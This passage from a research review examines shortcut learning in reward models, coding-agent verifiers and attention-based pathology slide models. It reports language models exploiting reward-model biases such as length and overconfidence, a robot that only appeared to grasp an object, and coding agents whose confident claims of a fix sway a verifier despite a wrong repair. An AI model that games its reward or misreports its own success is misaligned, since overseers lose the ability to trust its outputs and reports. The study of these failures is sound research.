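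These findings resemble the hospital signatures in pathology. In both cases, the cue concerns where the data came from, was not given to the model explicitly, and can raise accuracy on held-out examples from the same sources. Like many hospital results, the recruitment result is also ambiguous, because recruitment wave and education almost coincide and the data cannot show which of the two mattered.

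The comparison is weaker for the identity of the writer, because a better language model does write better answers, whereas a hospital's scanner does not cause a mutation. The reward models' average scores for the 21 writers closely followed the raters' scores (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). The writer's style is therefore a useful proxy for quality, but it would fail if a weak model learned to imitate a strong one or happened to write a good answer.

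Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on whole groups of users or whole language models held out from training, much like the preserved-site split, but their own experiment held out only individual users. They also describe their results as associations, not causal estimates. They trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy was highest after one, so reward models trained in the usual way may memorise less.

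### Scoring a solution without its question

If a reward model relies on whether a solution looks like a good one, the question may have little effect on the score. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They removed the question, replaced it with a different one, or changed its numbers at random. In other tests, they kept the question and cut out part of the solution. They measured how much each change moved the scores of up to 32 solutions per question.

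Removing the question generally affected the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question affected them more, and changing the numbers affected them most, especially on school mathematics problems. The reward models therefore did compare the solution with the question when they received one.

The researchers also had each reward model use the altered inputs to select one solution from several. The table gives the percentage of selected solutions that were correct, averaged over four problem sets. The outcome reward model chose from eight solutions by a small Llama model, and the process reward model chose from 16 by a stronger Qwen model.

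| Input to the reward model | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 67.4 |
| Full solution only | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Another question and full solution | 24.0 | 64.7 |
| Question and first half of solution | 32.6 | 64.5 |

Without the question, the process reward model lost only 0.2 points, but selection with it had improved accuracy by only 3.0 points. The outcome reward model lost 3.0 of its 10.4-point improvement, so only the first loss can fairly be called "little". With the wrong question, both reward models lost almost all the benefit of selection or more.

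Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on whether they are consistent instead of whether they correctly answer the question. Their controlled edits show what affects the scores, but the conclusion goes further than the results. A solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, and a human teacher could also find many mistakes without seeing the question. The question also matters less for ranking the candidates because they all answer the same one. A stronger test would pair the correct question with a flawless solution to a slightly different one.

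### When raters prefer the longer answer

People may prefer a long answer for good reasons, for example because it explains a step that the short one leaves out. In that case, a reward model that favours the long answer has learned what the raters value. *RRM* proves that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish a feature that influences the raters from one that merely accompanies what they like.

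Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, propose that preferring a longer answer is acceptable if its content is better, and indicates length bias if its content is the same or worse. To apply this rule to many pairs, they rewrite an answer at a different length with the same meaning and check whether the reward model's preference reverses. If a 400-word answer beats a 200-word answer but loses when cut to 200 words with no loss of content, length probably decided the original comparison. They flag a pair as biased when more than half of such comparisons reverse, and use the edited pairs for retraining.

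Whether a cue counts as spurious still depends on what developers want. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that human annotators often prefer longer answers even when the content is the same. If a reward model learns this preference, the error comes from the labels, as it did in OpenAI's experiment with a robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

To find out what raters like, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on edited answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite each answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

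Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs that differed in list formatting. People liked lists too, so the models' preference for them mostly matches human taste. Disagreement exceeded 50% for both vague answers and unnecessary jargon. Disagreement over length was between these levels but still substantial, so the raters' taste can explain only part of the models' preference for longer answers.

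The training data favored jargon only slightly. When just one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18 in the Bradley-Terry model. A bonus this small rarely matters when one answer is clearly better, but it decides every comparison between answers that are otherwise identical. The edited pairs may therefore exaggerate how often jargon changes the outcome in ordinary use. A language model trained on the scores could still collect the bonus in every answer, as the robot arm did with its small bonus for speed.

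### Treating several shortcuts together

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, treat length, tone and sycophancy as one problem. They define shortcuts, much as Geirhos and colleagues do, as spurious attributes that correlate with preference labels in the training data and earn high rewards without reflecting what developers intend.

Their method begins by measuring each attribute. Simple rules compute length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates others, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. With φⱼ for the value of attribute j, A for the chosen answer and B for the rejected one, the loss is

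loss = −log σ(S(A) − S(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−(φⱼ(A) − φⱼ(B))² / ωⱼ²)

The weights αⱼ add up to 1, and ωⱼ sets how quickly a difference in attribute j counts as large. K is 1 when the two answers have identical attributes and approaches 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting λ₁K makes the reward model separate similar answers by a slightly wider margin, so training emphasizes pairs where the shortcuts cannot explain the choice. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each attribute within a batch of training examples, and it directly discourages scores that rise or fall with length or flattery. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ never exceed 0.1.

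Ye and colleagues evaluated the method on two benchmarks that they treat as out-of-distribution. On RewardBench, their reward model scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival and 84.7% for a standard Bradley-Terry model of the same size. On RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in content and style, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best rival. But on RM-Bench's hardest level it scored only 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, while one rival scored 53.0%.

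The gains are consistent with less reliance on shortcuts, but the benchmarks do not isolate a particular cue. The researchers also report that their reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, while an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. This evidence is only correlational, and training had directly penalised some of these correlations. The measured attributes also include helpfulness, which a reward model should presumably reward.

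They also tested the method after optimisation, using their reward model either to select the best of eight answers or to label preferences for further training. Language models that used it in these ways won more comparisons against GPT-4 than those that used the alternatives, and their answers were of moderate length. Improvement in such comparisons is more relevant than a low correlation, but other biases may still have grown.

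### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, looked for such side effects. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for length:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

With λ = 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points and a 100-token answer loses 4. The researchers compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

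The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the trained model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU did not change. Training on the reward model without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the harm.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. If a reward model favours both length and confidence, a language model trained with a penalty on length can still earn reward by sounding confident. This explanation fits the earlier tests, in which the same reward model's accuracy fell by 27.1 points when the correct answer contained a hedge. Shorter answers may also have left the language model less room to work out a fact, which could explain some of its lost accuracy even if it did not switch to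 exploiting a different bias.

This is the clearest evidence here of harm after optimisation, though it concerns an attempted correction. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction removes a bias, shifts the pressure to another bias, or goes too far. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because training leads the language model to write different answers. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in the language model's answers after optimisation. None of the 30 corrections they surveyed was published with enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias.

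## Do attention maps show what a slide model relied on?

Testing for a shortcut by editing the cue takes effort and requires suspecting that cue first. Looking at a slide model's attention heatmap seems easier, but even if the brightest tiles contain the tumour, the model may not have based its diagnosis on it.

### A tile's weight and its contribution

Attention pooling averages the tiles' embeddings hₖ, using the weights aₖ, to form the summary z. Suppose the classifier that follows is linear, meaning that it multiplies the summary by learned coefficients u and adds up the results. The slide's score is then a weighted sum of scores for single tiles:

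score = u · z = Σₖ aₖsₖ, where sₖ = u · hₖ

A positive score is evidence for cancer and a negative score is evidence against it. Here is a slide with three tiles:

| Tile | Attention weight | Tile score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | 0.62 |

Tile A is by far the brightest on the attention map but supplies only 0.07 of the 0.62. Nearly all the evidence comes from tile B. Tile C counts against cancer, which the map cannot show because attention weights are never negative.

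Removing tiles makes the mismatch worse, because the softmax then divides the weight among the remaining tiles. Removing tile A, the brightest, raises the weights of B and C to 0.67 and 0.33. Someone checking the map this way would expect the cancer score to fall, but it almost triples, from 0.62 to 1.83. Removing tile B instead lowers the score to about 0.03.

### A cue on every tile

Now suppose that a stain adds the same vector c to every tile's embedding. Because the weights add up to 1,

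Σₖ aₖ(hₖ + c) = Σₖ aₖhₖ + c

All of c reaches the summary, whatever the weights are. If u · c is 2, the example slide's score rises from 0.62 to 2.62, and the predicted probability of cancer rises from 65% to 93%. The weights are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the attention map does not change.

In a real model, the attention weights might change slightly because the model computes them from the altered embeddings. If the raw attention scores were linear in the embeddings, adding c to every embedding would change every score by the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the change. The tanh in Ilse and colleagues' formula prevents exact cancellation, but the resulting change in the weights could not be used to locate c, because c is equally present everywhere.

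A map of contributions would not locate the stain's effect either. The contributions of A, B and C would become 1.47, 1.00 and 0.15, so the map would divide the effect among the tiles according to their attention. A reader would probably attribute it to whatever tissue is in tile A.

These results are derived mathematically, not measured on a trained model. They assume a single set of attention weights that add up to 1, a linear classifier, and a stain that moves every embedding by the same amount. A real stain probably affects some kinds of tissue more than others, and in a classifier with several layers the contributions don't simply add up. The derivations show that an attention map can be misleading about what a model relied on, but finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

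### The case for attention maps

Ilse and colleagues wanted to combine the strengths of two older designs. Models that score each instance separately are easy to interpret, but their scores are often inaccurate. Models that pool embeddings tend to classify bags better but give no instance scores. Ilse and colleagues hoped attention weights would allow accurate classification and give some indication of which instances mattered. Doctors would want to see the suspicious regions along with a diagnosis, and Ilse and colleagues also cited the European Union's data protection law, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation.

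They claimed, fairly cautiously, that the positive instances in a positive bag should ideally receive high attention weights, and that the weights can serve as a "proxy" for instance scores.

On an easy task, attention can pick out tumour tiles very well, though not in every model. CAMELYON16 is a public set of lymph node slides, some with breast cancer metastases, in which the tumour tiles are annotated. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measured how well attention ranked these tiles above the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking. Ordinary attention pooling scored 93.2. TransMIL, whose attention is spread over several layers, scored only 28.2, even though it classified whole slides almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

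*DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports that attention heatmaps of slides without a tumour always contained strong false positive regions. This is partly because the weights must add up to 1 even when there is nothing to find, and software usually rescales them for display so that the highest weight on each slide becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. If the weights on a tumour-free slide ranged only from 0.00009 to 0.00011, the map would still use the full range of colours.

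A model can also attend to tumour tiles and still rely on their stain, so a map that finds the tumour doesn't necessarily explain the prediction. To learn whether a map is faithful, researchers have to compare it with what changes the model's output.

### Digits with known evidence

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, started with artificial tasks in which they knew what each instance should contribute. The bags contained images of handwritten digits:

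- **4-Bags:** the label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
- **Pos-Neg:** 4, 6 and 8 count as positive and 5, 7 and 9 as negative. The bag is positive if it contains more different positive digits than negative ones.
- **Adjacent Pairs:** the bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as 2 and 3.

They compared attention with several other ways of scoring instances. The "single" method runs the model on a bag containing only one instance and uses the output as that instance's score. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input feature along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share of it among the neurons that fed into that neuron. In the three-tile example, the single method would return the tile scores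 (0.1, 3.0 and −0.5) and LRP would return the contributions (0.07, 0.60 and −0.05).

The results below are for a model with attention pooling. The score averages how well a method ranks supporting digits at the top and opposing digits at the bottom, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
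| Single | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Attention did barely better than random scores on Pos-Neg, but half of this measure concerns evidence against the label, which attention cannot separate from evidence for it. Chraki and colleagues repeated two of the tasks and also reported the supporting half alone. On 4-Bags, attention scored 86.8 out of 100 for finding digits that supported the label, compared with 87.9 for the single method and 30.6 for random scores. Attention scored only 53.1 when the measure also included digits that opposed the label.

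### Removing tiles from real slides

Nobody knows the true contribution of each tile on a real slide, so Hense and colleagues tested each map by removing tiles, starting with those it ranked most important, and recording how the model's prediction changed. They scored the map by the area under the curve of the prediction against the fraction of tiles removed. If a prediction stays at 1 until half the tiles are gone and then drops to 0, the area is 0.5. If it drops after a tenth of the tiles, the area is 0.1. A lower area means the map identified tiles the model needed.

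They used four tasks: detecting metastases in CAMELYON16, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, detecting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck tumours, and predicting mutations in the gene TP53 in lung cancer. The test covered only slides that the model had classified correctly. With attention pooling, the average areas were:

| Task | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
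| Metastases | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Lung cancer type | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| HPV infection | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TP53 mutation | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Attention maps therefore contained some information about what the model used, except perhaps in the HPV task, but less than the other methods provided. The gap was smallest in the metastasis task, where attention also locates tumours well.

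The alternatives also have weaknesses. In a transformer, tiles affect one another before pooling, so examining a tile on its own may not be very informative. One such model wrongly classified an HPV-positive tumour as negative, with a score close to 0. The single method gave every tile of that slide a score between 0.95 and 0.97, as if each were strong evidence for the virus. LRP showed supporting evidence at the edge of the tumour and stronger opposing evidence inside it. A pathologist then found a higher density of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) at the edge, which is a known but unreliable sign of HPV.

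### A comparison across 60 settings

*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, extended the test to 60 settings by combining ten datasets, two foundation models and three ways of pooling tiles. The tasks now included predicting survival and regression tasks such as predicting how active a gene is.

For each slide and each map, they sorted the tiles into 100 groups by importance and removed one group at a time, once in each direction. The measure of faithfulness is

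gain = (area when the least important tiles go first) − (area when the most important tiles go first)

If the areas are 0.9 and 0.3, the gain is 0.6. A map with no information should have a gain of about 0. Researchers who test heatmaps on ordinary images have to fill in the parts they remove, and the filling may confuse the model. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that slide models avoid this problem because they accept any number of tiles, so removed tiles don't need to be replaced.

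They ranked six methods and a random map on every slide. The single method had the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7, followed by LRP at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was more competitive in classification than in regression or survival, but in many settings its maps were little better than random ones. LRP was best for transformers, and the single method was best for the other two designs.

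This is strong evidence against treating an attention map as an explanation by default. But neither removal study included a planted confounder, and a faithful map can highlight a pen mark if the model uses it. The test also cannot detect reliance on a cue that is present in every tile. In the earlier stain example, removing tile B would lower the score only from 2.62 to about 2.03, because the remaining tiles still carry all of c. A map could rank the tiles correctly and have a good gain even though most of the score came from the stain.

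Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also compared heatmaps with gene activity that other researchers had measured at each location on four breast cancer slides. They cut the slides into small regions, trained a model to predict a gene's total activity in a region from the image, and checked whether its heatmaps matched the measured activity tile by tile. For the gene FASN, LRP, integrated gradients and the single method gave correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 on three of the four slides. Attention gave consistently lower correlations. For ERBB2, even the better methods had correlations of only about 0.15 on one slide.

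A stain that is uniform across a slide could not produce such a match within the slide, so the high correlations make that kind of shortcut less likely. They do not rule out a local confounder, such as another tissue feature that tends to appear where the gene is active.

All these maps also score each tile separately, which makes it hard to show that two regions mattered only in combination. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable decision rules.

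### Training a second attention map

Instead of replacing attention maps, some researchers try to make them more faithful. Chraki and colleagues add a second set of attention weights to the model. The first set produces the diagnosis as usual. The second passes the same tiles through the same classifier, but training pushes it towards a different answer while keeping its raw scores close to those of the first. The loss is

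L = L_class + αL_diff + λL_close

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. L_diff is small when the first set of weights gives more evidence for the correct label than the second does. L_close measures the distance between the two sets of raw scores, and the constants α and λ set the strength of the added terms. Tiles that get more attention in the second map than in the first should be evidence against the diagnosis.

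On 4-Bags, the score for supporting and opposing evidence together rose from 53.1 to 89.7. The score for supporting evidence alone stayed at 86.8, so the improvement came from the separate map for the opposing digits. On Adjacent Pairs, the score for supporting evidence also rose, from 76.9 to 85.7. On CAMELYON16, ordinary attention scored 93.2 for locating tumour tiles, and the method's two versions scored 94.8 and 91.7.

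Chraki and colleagues also ran a removal test on breast cancer slides. With their method, the model's confidence fell smoothly as they removed the most important tiles. With ordinary attention pooling, it did not fall steadily. The three-tile example could also produce this pattern. The comparison slightly favours the new method, which ranked tiles by the difference between its two maps instead of by attention alone.

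*Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* presents a related method that measures how much attention contributes to a prediction and trains the model to increase that contribution. According to Chraki and colleagues, the method does this by comparing the learned weights with random ones. It behaved similarly to their own method in the removal test but classified slides less accurately.

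Chraki and colleagues motivate their work partly by the risk that attention focuses on spurious regions, but they did not plant any such regions. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation, their added term, L_diff, cannot discourage reliance on a slide-wide cue c. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so both summaries contain all of c, which cancels when L_diff compares them.

### Testing attended tiles against normal tissue

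Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, asked whether the tiles that receive high attention are even unusual. They compared each one with normal tissue:

1. Take slides without cancer that played no part in training, and set the attention threshold so that only 5% of their tiles exceed it.
2. On a new slide, select every tile above the threshold.
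3. For each selected tile, find the three most similar tiles in a separate collection of normal tissue, and use the most central of the three as the reference.
4. Test whether the selected tile differs from its reference by more than random noise would explain.

An ordinary significance test would be invalid because the data determine which tiles the researchers compare. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore calculate how likely the observed difference would be among only the datasets that would lead to the same tile selection. In simulations with a very strict attention threshold, a test that ignored the selection produced far too many false positives, while their test kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

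On CAMELYON16 slides with large metastases, 57.0% of 1,962 attended tiles differed significantly from normal tissue, compared with 3.7% of 297 on normal slides. High attention was therefore often a sign of unusual tissue, but the other 43% of attended tiles on the cancer slides showed no significant difference. Some of those tiles may still have contained tumour, because a test can miss a real difference and the researchers had reduced each tile's embedding from 1,536 numbers to 192 to keep the calculation stable.

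The method doesn't show whether the model relied on a tile. A pen mark would also differ from normal tissue, so it would probably pass the test. Differences in staining could have the same effect, which is partly why the researchers used slides from a single hospital.

### Planting text, blur and red lines

The most direct way to test whether attention maps reveal a shortcut is to create a shortcut deliberately. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, did this for chest X-rays by systematically adding confounders to the training and test images. Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, adapted the idea to slides and attention pooling.

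The researchers used the 399 slides of CAMELYON16, cut into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, and altered tiles only on slides with metastases. The three alterations were the words "Clever Hans" written across the tile at a random position and angle, a blur, and a red line imitating a pen mark. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.) In one set of experiments, every cancer slide contained altered tiles, and the researchers varied the number of altered tiles. In the other, they varied the share of cancer slides with alterations and altered about half the tiles on each of those slides.

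The models learned to use the cues. With a few small exceptions, their AUROC rose as the alterations became more common in the training and test slides. The rise was generally smaller when only some of the cancer slides had the cue, so a small amount of a consistent cue may mislead a model more than a large amount of an occasional one.

To evaluate the maps, Albuquerque and colleagues ran each model on test slides with and without the alterations. They kept only the slides whose prediction changed, since the cue had clearly mattered there, and then calculated two measures.

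The first is confounder robustness. For each of these slides, take the 20% of tiles with the most attention and compare two shares:

precision = (altered tiles among the top 20%) / (all tiles in the top 20%)

prevalence = (altered tiles on the slide) / (all tiles on the slide)

Confounder robustness is the fraction of slides on which precision is higher than prevalence. The second measure is the correlation between a slide's attention weights before and after the alteration. A value of 1 means the pattern of attention did not change.

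As the alterations became more common, confounder robustness rose and the correlation fell. Attention generally moved to the altered tiles, but how reliably depended on the type and amount of the cue. When only a small share of cancer slides had a cue, confounder robustness rose much more for text than for blur or red lines. The correlation was especially low for blur. Albuquerque and colleagues suspect that the model could extract little from blurred tiles, which made the tiles' attention weights erratic. A low correlation shows only that attention changed, so attention could also have moved away from the blurred tiles.

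This is the best direct evidence that attention maps can reveal a shortcut on slides, but the test was lenient. Suppose 500 of a slide's 1,000 tiles are altered. The map passes if at least 101 of the 200 most attended tiles are altered, though random weights would give 100 on average. A pathologist would hardly notice the cue on a map that only just passed.

Limiting the evaluation to slides whose prediction changed also made the task easier. On other slides, the cue might have raised the model's confidence without changing the diagnosis, and the study does not show whether the maps would have revealed that. Outside an experiment, nobody has a clean copy of each slide to compare against to find out which predictions depend on the cue.

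Finally, every cue was local, unlike the hospital signatures described earlier. Confounder robustness could not detect a slide-wide cue, because if every tile is altered, precision and prevalence are both 100%, and no map can pass.

Albuquerque and colleagues also tested a more natural cue, variation in the size of cell nuclei. Nuclear size varies more among cancer cells than among healthy lymphocytes, so this variation is a real sign of metastasis. They removed tiles with large nuclei from the cancer slides until the variation was about the same in slides with and without cancer. The AUROC fell more than when they removed the same number of tiles at random, which suggests that the model had used the variation, although removing those tiles probably also removed other signs of cancer. The experiment tested a suspected cue by changing the slides and measuring the predictions, without using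 attention maps.

### When the user does not know the artifact

Albuquerque and colleagues knew which tiles they had altered, but a developer inspecting a new model does not have that information. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tested methods that explain a trained model using its gradients, concepts chosen by the user, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. They did not test attention maps.

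Researchers planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. A model counted as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it predict that class more than 85% of the time. It counted as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

Using a measure of visual similarity in which 1 means identical, they made three main comparisons for the gradient maps. The figures are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

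| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a map showing only the tag | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm reliance on a visible cue when the user knows what to look for. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, since maps of sound models also highlighted the tag to some extent. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

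The last row represents a user who has no images with the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user to the fault. The evidence for this is less clear, because the two models' maps did look different: three of the four gradient methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper classes as weak similarity. But a user normally sees only one model's maps, and would need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ before treating a difference as a warning.

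Their experiment with people is easier to interpret. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible spurious cues and others were not. The median ratings of the faulty model were:

| Explanation shown | Without warning | With warning |
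|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient map | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made participants more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how much the model depends on named concepts, so someone has to think of the cue and include it among them.

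### Can software see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which pointed at the planted cue when a model was faulty, and random ones. The two kinds received nearly the same scores. On the measure for known cues, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the random maps 0.965. On the comparison of clean images, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the random maps 0.996.

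Their alternative is to replace the user with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models on images with a planted cue and 100 on clean images.
2. Produce explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model is faulty.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 means the classifier learned nothing from the explanations. Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, depending on the cue, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on a set of three-dimensional shapes. Accuracy on the three-dimensional set stayed above 0.98 even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes never paired with it. People could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

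One of the cues was noise added to every pixel, which is more like a stain than a tag is. The classifier's accuracy for this cue was 0.72 on the first set and 0.99 on the second. So a cue that covers the whole image can leave traces in a heatmap, even though the heatmap cannot show where the cue is. This is consistent with the arithmetic of attention, because integrated gradients assigns a value to every pixel and these models did not pool tiles with a single set of weights.

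The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues found that people could not identify an unknown cue from explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues found that the explanations do contain information about it. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 70 models with the same cue it later had to detect. A developer who can train those models already knows the cue and could test for it by adding it to some images and checking whether the predictions change. The classifier would help with unknown shortcuts only if it could recognise cues it wasn't trained on.

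Heatmaps can still suggest a cue that nobody had thought of, especially when combined with other records. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues applied LRP to a transformer that detects HPV in head and neck tumours, to find the tenth of each slide that gave the most evidence for infection. They counted the cells of each type in these areas and grouped the HPV-positive slides by those counts. In one group, much of the evidence came from immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide in that group came from the tonsil.

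HPV-positive tumours often grow in the tonsil, so the model may have recognised the organ instead of the infection. That shortcut would work for most patients but fail on tonsil tumours without the virus. The researchers could not have suspected it from the heatmap alone, because immune cells are also a genuine sign of HPV. They noticed the pattern by comparing many slides and knowing where each tumour came from. To confirm it, they would have to test the model on tonsil tumours with and without HPV.

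## What has attention shown in reward models that read whole episodes?

A verifier built from a language model has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, called heads. To make an attention map of an episode, researchers have to choose which layers and heads to combine. They have done this for coding agents and chatbots, and some have used the combined weights as rewards for individual tokens.

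### How a verifier learns from whole attempts

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early verifier for coding agents. SWE-Gym contains 2,438 real programming tasks from 11 Python projects, with tests for each task. The researchers used the tests to label agents' attempts and trained a Qwen language model to answer YES or NO. Shum and colleagues later used the same method.

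The training set contained 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 443 of the successes, and the researchers' own agent produced the other 875. The researchers matched each group with an equal number of failures from the same source. Without this matching, the style of one group could have predicted success. If GPT-4o and Claude succeeded at different rates, the verifier could still have benefited from telling them apart.

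They tested the verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks from real projects. Their agent solved 20.6% of the tasks with a single attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose one of 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

A verifier trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at about 22%. This training hardly helped it judge a different agent, though the training set was probably also smaller.

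### Which parts of an attempt help the verifier?

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a similar verifier on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful, and examined what it relied on. Its input consisted mainly of the patch (the final changes to the code) and the trajectory, which included the agent's "thoughts", the text in which it plans and comments on its work.

Their agent solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt. They then collected 26 attempts per task, which included a correct one for 64.4% of tasks. To find out which information mattered, they trained separate verifiers with parts of the input missing:

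| Verifier's input | Accuracy | Success rate of the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

The verifier that was given only the patch made the worst choices, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. Jain and colleagues conclude that verifiers rely heavily on features of the trajectory, such as the agent's thoughts.

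The results for the thoughts are more mixed. Removing them eliminated 3.05 of the 3.81 points of accuracy that the trajectory added, but only 1.4 of the 5.2 points that it added when the reward model was used to choose attempts. The 1.4 points amount to seven tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit in choosing came from the rest of the trajectory, which includes the output of tests the agent ran.

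Removing the thoughts also leaves some claims of success in place. The command an agent uses to submit its work can include a summary, and in one of the paper's examples the summary begins with "Fixed".

Each row of the table describes a newly trained verifier, so the table shows which information is useful to a verifier but not what the full verifier used. A verifier trained only on patches has to learn to judge code as well as it can, while one that also sees the thoughts might or might not judge code as carefully. To measure how much the full verifier relies on the thoughts, researchers would have to edit the thoughts in finished attempts and see how the same verifier's scores change.

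The results also don't show that the thoughts are a shortcut, because the thoughts made the verifier more accurate on software projects outside its training data. They therefore contained real evidence about success. For instance, an agent's comments might reveal that it has misunderstood the bug or that a test is still failing.

However, the agent that made the new test attempts had also produced some of the training attempts, so the experiment could not have revealed whether the reward model relied on a cue based on this agent's habits.

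### A wrong repair and a confident agent

Jain and colleagues then examined the verifier's attention:

1. Give the verifier a complete attempt and let it predict YES or NO.
2. Record how much attention each token of the attempt receives at the moment of this prediction.
3. Slide a window along the attempt and average the attention of the tokens inside it.
4. Display the windows with the highest averages.

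Jain and colleagues illustrate the result with a repair to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The repair was wrong, but the verifier predicted YES. One of the two windows with the most attention contained a list in which the agent claimed to have reproduced the issue, implemented a fix and handled the edge cases. The other began with "Great! The fix works", followed by an explanation of the bug. They warn that a verifier may use such sentiment as a proxy for correctness instead of evaluating the code.

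This is a plausible account of the mistake, but the only evidence for it is one attempt. The paper doesn't show the corresponding windows for an attempt the verifier judged correctly. If the verifier also attends to the closing summary when it is right, its attention doesn't explain this mistake.

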